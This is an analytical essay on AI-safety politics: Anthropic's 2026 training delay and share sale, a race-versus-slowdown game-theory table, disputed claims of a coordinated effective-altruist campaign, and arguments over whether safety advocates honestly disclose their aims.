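Two months later, Anthropic did slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic used the time to protect its models from theft and moved technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than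 a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

These delays followed the principles Amodei had proposed, but no law or agreement required them. He was still outlining legislation that might bind his competitors.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blog's writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures might cost revenue. The writer complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a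 risk and to the public as leadership. But both descriptions can be true, and anyone could read the prospectus, so the prospectus counts in Anthropic's favour on the Disclosure test.

Karpf raised a different objection to the share sale in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Although postponing the sale would not by itself have made any model safer, going ahead gave Anthropic outside shareholders who stood to lose money from every further delay in training. This made Amodei's promise to postpone training again if necessary more expensive to keep.

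### Why a company might not slow down alone

Amodei's defence is that AI companies face a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all the companies showed restraint, but any company that did so alone would lose. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. This table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B slows down | B races |
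|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies do best if they slow down together, because each gains more from a lower risk of disaster than it loses in sales. But if A slows down while B races, A loses its customers and the danger remains. In a simple model, the outcome is worth 3 to A if both slow down, 0 if only A does, 2 if only B does, and 1 if neither does. If q is the chance that B slows down, slowing is worth 3q to A on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing is better only when q is more than one half. So two companies that both sincerely want a slowdown will still race if each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to slow down.

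Outside evaluators could help by letting A see that B has really slowed down, which raises q and makes it safe for A to do the same. But evaluators may not be enough if racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, because the winner takes the whole market. A then does better by racing whatever B does, even if it is certain that B will slow down. Only a penalty would change A's choice. If a regulator imposes a fine worth 2 on any company that races, slowing down becomes the better choice in every case.

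Karpf's criticism of Amodei's plan is strongest on embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish the banks. Anthropic's evaluators have no such power, and Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given their evaluators the full access that employees have. The American Conservative adds that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. In November, Amodei did ask for legislation to make testing and embedded evaluators compulsory.

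The same problem arises between countries. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, both sides would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, as in the table above. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei wants to restrict China's supply of chips while America slows down, which the newspaper takes as a sign that he expects China to sprint. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, and taking away its chips does not have that effect. If this is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China may do more for a joint slowdown than export controls would.

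The collective-action reply defends a company that keeps training and selling models while it campaigns for a law that would restrain everyone. Similarly, few people who want higher taxes send the government extra money. The reply also explains why Anthropic accepts only a 14-day wait on its own but, according to Tech Trenches, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. A sincere company should be willing to do a little alone and much more when its rivals must do the same.

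The reply does not excuse a company that refuses easy precautions, such as reporting incidents, or that lobbies against the common rules it claims to want. It also does not fully justify dropping Anthropic's old pledge to pause. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and such a pledge is most useful when pausing would require a sacrifice. The company would have misled people less if it had said from the start that it would pause only if others did too.

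The table also assumes a race that Anthropic helped to create. Amodei admits to "a real tension". He wants to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. For the strategy to reduce the risk, rivals must copy Anthropic's caution more than they respond to its speed. They have copied some of the caution, as when Amodei promised to let evaluators in and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's existence has sped up OpenAI.

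People who want a longer halt think Amodei exaggerates the downsides of stopping. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years to make the risk very small, much longer than America's lead. If they are right, the domestic slowdown that Amodei emphasizes cannot achieve what he promises, even if he sincerely supports it.

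### Claims of a coordinated campaign

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed that effective altruists had planned the public demand for a slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the research on AI safety. The newspaper said that people connected with the movement had used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to prepare the way for Amodei's essay.

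The best evidence of planning concerns Coxon, who announced on X in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes earlier. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and the chief lawyer of Encode AI, a non-profit that had supported the employees' letter. Some of these people must have known about the announcement in advance. But people who resign in protest often speak to journalists first, and Coxon accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so his announcement was an odd way to help Amodei.

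Much of the rest of the article is a list of jobs, donors, friendships and forum accounts. Some of the connections are real, but the newspaper gets others wrong or makes them look more significant than they are:

- **The letter.** The Stanford Review says that the employees called on the government to slow AI development. They asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible.
- **Amodei and Paul Christiano.** The newspaper says that Amodei lived and worked with Christiano, who founded the organisation where the evaluator METR began. Both claims are correct. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, disclosed the shared house in 2017, and the two men worked together on safety at OpenAI.
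- **Page Hedley.** He helps to lead Guidelight, the other non-profit that supported the letter. The article links him to the disgraced cryptocurrency investor Sam Bankman-Fried through a charity that took money from Bankman-Fried's fund. But it dates Hedley's work there to 2024 and 2025, and the fund had collapsed in 2022.
- **Steven Adler.** The newspaper counts his time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to effective altruism. The institute is better known for promoting technological progress, which makes it a strange place to find a plot against it.
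- **Jaan Tallinn.** According to the article, he founded and leads the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several founders, as was Max Tegmark.
- **Donations.** The article says that two members of Congress who proposed AI bills took money from Anthropic. Federal law forbids companies to donate directly to candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a political action committee.

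The Stanford Review missed a stronger connection between Amodei and Hedley. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a New Yorker report that Amodei hired Hedley to advise OpenAI in 2017. Hedley gave its executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. This proposal closely resembles the second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 plan. The connection makes cooperation between the two men more plausible, but it also suggests that Amodei had taken the idea seriously since 2017, before Anthropic existed.

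Alexander was responding to the theory that AI companies invent dangers to raise their share prices or win favourable rules, not to the Stanford Review. He points out that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about the policy, because a sincerely frightened executive can still prefer the regulation that helps his own company.

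Others have accused the critics of coordinating. In September, before the Stanford Review article appeared, the site Model Republic published Johnston's (2026) *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis of more than 10,000 posts on X. Johnston found that accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future had promoted the same attacks on AI safety advocates. Those attacks rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston acknowledged that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some of the loudest critics had no known ties to the industry.

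Johnston's evidence has a similar weakness to the newspaper's. He searched for accounts that were already making these attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. One would also expect a sudden increase after a famous resignation if many people reacted independently.

Even proof of coordination would not show that either side was insincere. People who share a belief often plan together to spread it, and political campaigns do so openly. To show insincerity, the Stanford Review would need something like a private message in which an organiser admitted that the Hugging Face attack was harmless, or that the real aim was to keep competitors out. It offers no such evidence, and it questions the network's "ultimate motives" without identifying them.

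## Safety advocates who accuse their own side of concealment

Some people inside the safety movement have accused their colleagues of hiding their views. These critics hear what the movement's members say in private, whereas the Stanford Review had to infer a hidden purpose from jobs, donors and friendships. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe made the best-known accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Both wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, and they claimed that many people in AI safety privately agreed but would not say so.

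Leahy and Gabe describe the reasoning of a safety advocate who conceals their larger aim. The advocate believes that stopping AGI would be ideal but is politically impossible, and that anyone who asks for it loses credibility. The advocate therefore campaigns for something feasible and never mentions the larger aim, while taking care to say nothing false. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because the advocate can predict that listeners will end up with false beliefs.

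Leahy and Gabe accused people of hiding the belief that in a saner world, AGI progress would already have stopped, and that if it doesn't stop, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone will die. They named few of these people. They attributed the "loudest silence" to Paul Christiano, and they criticized ARC, the research group he founded, for calling responsible scaling policies, such as Anthropic's, a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They complained that the companies used this moderate position against them, and that people kept telling them they were a minority even within AI safety.

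If these advocates are right, the people they accuse are not using a motte-and-bailey. Someone who believes in a halt but publicly defends only milder rules always stays in the motte. That person passes the Retreat test but fails the Disclosure test.

### What the accused said they believed

Christiano replied in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if people built AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

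Christiano's estimates were public too. Control AI, a campaign group opposed to responsible scaling policies, had hired a truck to circle Parliament Square in London. The truck played a video of him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. The group's own website was still anonymous on 18 October 2023, and only later named a Conjecture employee as the campaign's director. One commenter asked Leahy and Gabe to disclose any connection with the group, while another defended anonymous political speech as protection against unfair retaliation.

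Another commenter replied in more detail, putting the chance of doom at roughly 35% but warning that the number was not well considered. The commenter thought a regulator who enforced good scaling policies could reduce the risk to below 5%, partly by stopping development where that seemed necessary. The commenter also thought many of the accused expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. By the break-even formula, a pause that removed all the danger would be worth up to 35% of AI's benefits if the only alternative were a 35% risk, but at most 5% if good regulation could bring the risk down to 5%. Someone with these beliefs could be terrified of AI and still sincerely prefer regulation to a pause.

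The commenter also distinguished between kinds of pause. Many people shared Belrose's worry about stopping only the training of larger models. They thought halting chip production would do far more good but would be extremely hard to arrange.

In another comment, the writer said they would "absolutely" press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, but did not think it very important to get everyone to say the same in public. A separate comment argued against asking governments for a generic pause, by analogy with climate change. In its writer's view, scientists had helped by warning that the climate was changing, but pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth had done harm.

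Leahy and Gabe treat "in a saner world we would stop" as a confession that a person wants governments to impose a halt. Many of those who replied believed the statement but did not want governments to impose a halt. Some critics still agreed that people should say publicly both what their ideal policy is and what they are asking for now, which would have settled much of the argument about who secretly believed what.

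### Is omission a lie?

In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, one of the two writers admitted that the first essay had lacked nuance. He defined lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The definition includes omission, misdirection and even accidents. It allows for justified lies, such as misleading a murderer about where a friend is hiding. He also thought an honest person could spread a group's lies by sincerely repeating arguments the group had polished to answer newcomers' doubts.

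The definition is too broad to support an accusation of bad faith. One reader of the original essay pointed out that people will wrongly assume he takes no iron supplement if he doesn't mention his weekly one, yet nobody would call him a liar. A person's opinion on human extinction matters more than their supplements, at least when they are advising a government about AI. But in that case the silence is wrong because the listener needs the information, and Leahy and Gabe would have to show that need case by case.

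They also described the motive as "personal gain", because people who stay quiet gain influence. A commenter objected that seeking influence to save the world is not personal gain in the usual sense. A colleague of Christiano's at ARC thought nobody should make such an accusation without very strong evidence, since it makes further discussion almost impossible.

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that people who keep their full beliefs to themselves make it harder for others to be honest, but she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She had once made very similar complaints, and became more sympathetic to people who work with government after she moved to Washington.

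### Talking about bioweapons instead

The best insider evidence of selective emphasis is a long comment by Eli Tyre, who talked to people in AI policy while helping to evaluate grants. By his account, many of them share some of their beliefs and leave out others that would hurt their credibility. They warn officials that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, which they consider a real danger. But he thought most of them worried more about AI taking over, and talked about biological weapons because officials would take that risk more seriously.

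Tyre did not call this lying, since nobody in politics volunteers every belief. He would call it lying if an official asked directly about a takeover and the adviser gave a lower risk than they believed. He guessed that many advisers would do that, but admitted he had no specific evidence. He also reported that established policy people discouraged outspoken newcomers, because a clumsy meeting can turn officials against an idea for months. If so, an adviser may be staying silent because of pressure from the others.

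A similar but angrier complaint appears in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer had found policy professionals "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, and invited other insiders to disagree. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* describes the reasoning behind such caution, which is that a weaker claim will make the speaker's general view seem normal "without triggering the immune response".

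One of Tyre's readers offered a real example from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Two witnesses played down talk of an apocalypse. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, answered "I don't know" and called it a really difficult question. He then recommended outside tests and audits, and controls on where large amounts of computing power go.

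The reader thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Another reader replied that the senator had mainly asked about timing, on which uncertainty is reasonable. A third thought Matheny had avoided the question without actively misleading anyone. Tyre suggested that Matheny could have answered openly by saying that forecasts in this field are very uncertain, but that the literature persuaded him the catastrophic concerns are credible.

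None of these accounts concerns the claim that safety helps progress. One commenter came close, citing a *Time* article that denied any trade-off between progress and safety as an example of misleading public statements, but did not show that the article's writer privately believed in such a trade-off. Insiders have therefore given fairly good evidence that some advocates talk about smaller dangers instead of larger ones, but very little that anyone uses a promise of growth to hide a plan for a halt.

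### Soares's dinner

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that this caution doesn't even work. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that he feared AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

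Soares couldn't share more details of such dinners, so his evidence was mainly the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. The book states the danger bluntly. He and his colleagues asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, reacted with interest or alarm.

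This was a better reception than Soares had expected, but it is weak evidence about officials in general. Even if only half of all national security professionals would praise the book, a random group of seven would include at least five who would about 23% of the time, and these seven were not a random group. Most elected officials and most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public, which suggests they still saw a political risk. Soares described these gaps himself in an essay that also asked readers to order the book.

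Tyre had also heard a secondhand anecdote on the other side, about an effective altruist in Washington who lost credibility by speaking openly about superintelligence.

Soares also said he had advised friends helping to draft SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that this advice had been wrong, because even the final bill was slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He argued that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary industrial regulation, and as evidence he quoted Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had warned that regulation would help China or protect large companies. He thought people find it "fishy" when someone who fears that everyone will die asks only for annual reports.

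The point about trust is a good one, but SB 1047 is a poor example of it. The bill did much more than require reports. Cruz and Vance had no vote on it, and speaking more frankly about extinction would not have answered Governor Newsom's main objection. Soares accepted that the outcome was consistent with both his view and his friend's. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

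The story shows that at least one of the bill's drafters heard the case for stressing extinction and thought a milder message would do better. Soares did not say that this friend wanted a halt.

### Malaria nets and artificial intelligence

Outsiders have made a broader accusation about effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had earlier written about the "technopanic" with Thierer, makes it in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. She claims that the movement's founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits by talking in public about helping the global poor when their real cause was the existential risk from AI. She relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp.

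In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) presents many of the same quotations. She watched effective altruism's online discussions for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. She distinguishes the movement's "public-facing" side, which asked people to give to proven charities, from its "core", which cared most about AI and the distant future. In her view, phrases such as "doing good" let the movement lead people from the first to the second. She calls this a motte-and-bailey. When critics attack the focus on AI, she writes, members retreat to the harmless idea of helping others.

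Some of the quotations are damaging:

- **2011.** A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, advised a related group to talk about "lives saved" in public and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk".
- **2013.** Yudkowsky wrote that the other parts of effective altruism mattered to him only because they brought people to "the actual plot".
- **2015.** Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities, like himself, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".
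- **2018.** Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising group put long-term causes first, but that it was much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

These show that some influential people recommended selective emphasis with AI in mind. They also show disagreement. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan urged effective altruists to name the cause they really thought best. Two years later, a guide for members warned that mentioning only popular causes might mislead people, and told members to bring up a wide range of causes.

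The focus on AI was not secret either. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote on a public forum in 2012 that existential risk dwarfed global poverty if one took the arguments seriously. By 2016, 80,000 Hours ranked AI among the world's most pressing problems and Open Philanthropy had made it a priority. Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". A student who joined to fight poverty and found a career adviser steering them towards AI had more reason to feel misled than a donor to a malaria charity, whose money still paid for bed nets. Some members did complain of a "bait-and-switch".

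But the quotations are about which cause deserves donations. They all predate the pause letter of March 2023, and in none of them does anyone recommend concealing a wish to halt AI. Gleiberman describes almost the opposite agenda. If the core was hiding anything about AI in 2015, it was a hope of building superintelligence safely. She writes that the core hoped for superintelligent AI and feared that technological stagnation would prevent it, and she lists OpenAI among the organisations it favoured.

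Weiss-Blatt also goes further than Gleiberman in questioning the movement's sincerity. Gleiberman has "no doubt" that everyone in the movement believes they are doing good, but thinks good intentions may still cause harm. Weiss-Blatt calls the poverty work a "mirage" and a public relations strategy. The documents support Gleiberman's more limited conclusion. They are still relevant to later campaigns because they show that the movement's leaders once discussed keeping quiet about AI, which gives outsiders a reason to check what the movement leaves out now.

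Gleiberman found that by 2006 Matheny was already presenting the reduction of existential risk as the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations. He therefore had a considered view that he could have given the senator, but he had also published on the subject, so the committee's staff could have found that view.

### What message testing would show

Weiss-Blatt's other evidence is that AI safety organisations constantly study how to target their messages by party, age, sex, education, job and place of residence. She gives no sample sizes or results in her Techdirt article, so it does not show which messages persuaded whom. But she does name the messages, "human extinction from AI" and "AI moratorium". These are the bailey, and an organisation that tests how best to ask for a moratorium is preparing to ask for one openly.

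Testing a message doesn't show that its senders disbelieve it. A health department may test whether warnings about cancer or about the price of cigarettes work better, and believe both. To show insincerity, a critic would need evidence that a campaign sent a message its own staff thought was false, or told one group that it wanted a ban and another that it didn't.

Testing messages can still make a campaign less informative. If a group has ten reasons for wanting a law and advertises only the most popular one, the public learns which reason is popular but little about why the group wants the law. Soares's claim that frankness works also needs to be tested. If about half of people support the proposal, a researcher would need roughly 1,600 people for each message to detect a difference of five percentage points between a blunt message and a cautious one. Congress has far fewer members than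 that, so the test would have to use voters instead.

### Influence and distrust

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a reason why selective emphasis may provoke the accusations it is meant to avoid. In his 2024 LessWrong post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its activities tend to increase its own power, whatever its members intend. Members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to shape what AI systems value. Outsiders can see the community's influence growing but can't inspect the motives behind it, so they push back. Ngo advised the community to focus more on being legitimate, for instance by informing the public, and on being competent.

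His argument does not depend on anyone lying. An adviser who talks only about bioweapons to keep access to officials may mean well. But if those officials later learn what the adviser feared most, they cannot easily tell strategic silence from a plot. According to the complaint in Elmore's thread, someone who reaches the top without ever expressing an opinion will find that nobody listens when they finally do.

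Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that the "doomers'" pursuit of influence has already defeated its purpose. He says people who feared AI helped to create the companies that now race to build it. Leahy and Gabe make the same complaint, noting that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have ties to the AI safety community.

One of their commenters defended the result, arguing that without those three companies, Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field, and their leaders would have dismissed the risk as science fiction. In the commenter's view, campaigners like Leahy get a hearing because the heads of the leading companies admit that AI could be catastrophic. Another reader doubted this and thought that researchers began to worry because AI became impressive, and would have worried whichever company had built it. Neither account can be tested, but the dispute is about whether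 the strategy worked, and its failure would not show that the people who followed it were dishonest.

### Leading with reasons the audience shares

Political philosophers have long argued about when people may defend a law with reasons other than their own. In his 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls allowed citizens to argue from premises that they don't accept but think their listeners do, which he called reasoning from conjecture. For example, an atheist might show a religious neighbour that the neighbour's own faith supports toleration. Rawls required the atheist to be sincere and to say that she does not share the faith.

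An advocate who doesn't care about economic growth could use this method with a senator who does. She could say that the senator values growth, explain why a safety law would promote it, and admit that her own reasons are different. Most people who make the pro-growth argument don't need conjecture, because they believe the argument themselves. They also have other reasons, which may matter more to them.

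The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman addressed that situation in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011). On his account, a speaker is sincere if she believes the reasons she offers are enough to justify the law, even if other reasons move her more. An advocate may believe that hospitals' trust in AI is enough to justify testing today's models, but she can hardly believe it is enough to justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence. If she offers it as the reason for the ban, she is insincere, even though the claim about hospitals is true.

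Three hypothetical advocates, Ann, Beth and Carl, testify for a bill that would require companies to test frontier models. All three think the benefit to hospitals is enough to justify the bill, and all three want a ban on superintelligence. Ann tells the committee both. Beth talks only about the hospitals. Carl does the same, and when a senator asks whether he wants to ban any kind of AI, he says no.

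Ann is honest by any standard, and Carl has lied. Beth is the difficult case. Leahy and Gabe would call her a liar if the senators came away thinking she wanted nothing more. Tyre would not, as long as Beth answered truthfully when asked. Beth also meets Schwartzman's condition, because she believes her reason is sufficient.

Whether Beth owes the senators more depends on what they need to know to judge the bill, and on her job. If the bill only makes companies publish test results, it will have the same effects whatever she hopes for. If it creates an agency that could later refuse to license new models, her aim is relevant, because she may be the first to ask the agency to use that power. Senators expect a campaigner to choose her best arguments, but if they had hired Beth to tell them what could go wrong with AI, leaving out the danger she feared most would be a serious failure.

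Leahy and Gabe acknowledge that people who speak openly, as Ann does, will suffer for it at first. Opponents can quote her wish for a ban as a reason to reject the testing bill, as some opponents of SB 1047 did with its backers' beliefs. If senators deny her the leeway Arnold asked for and vote against the testing bill only because she was frank about the ban, the next advocate has a good reason to behave like Beth.
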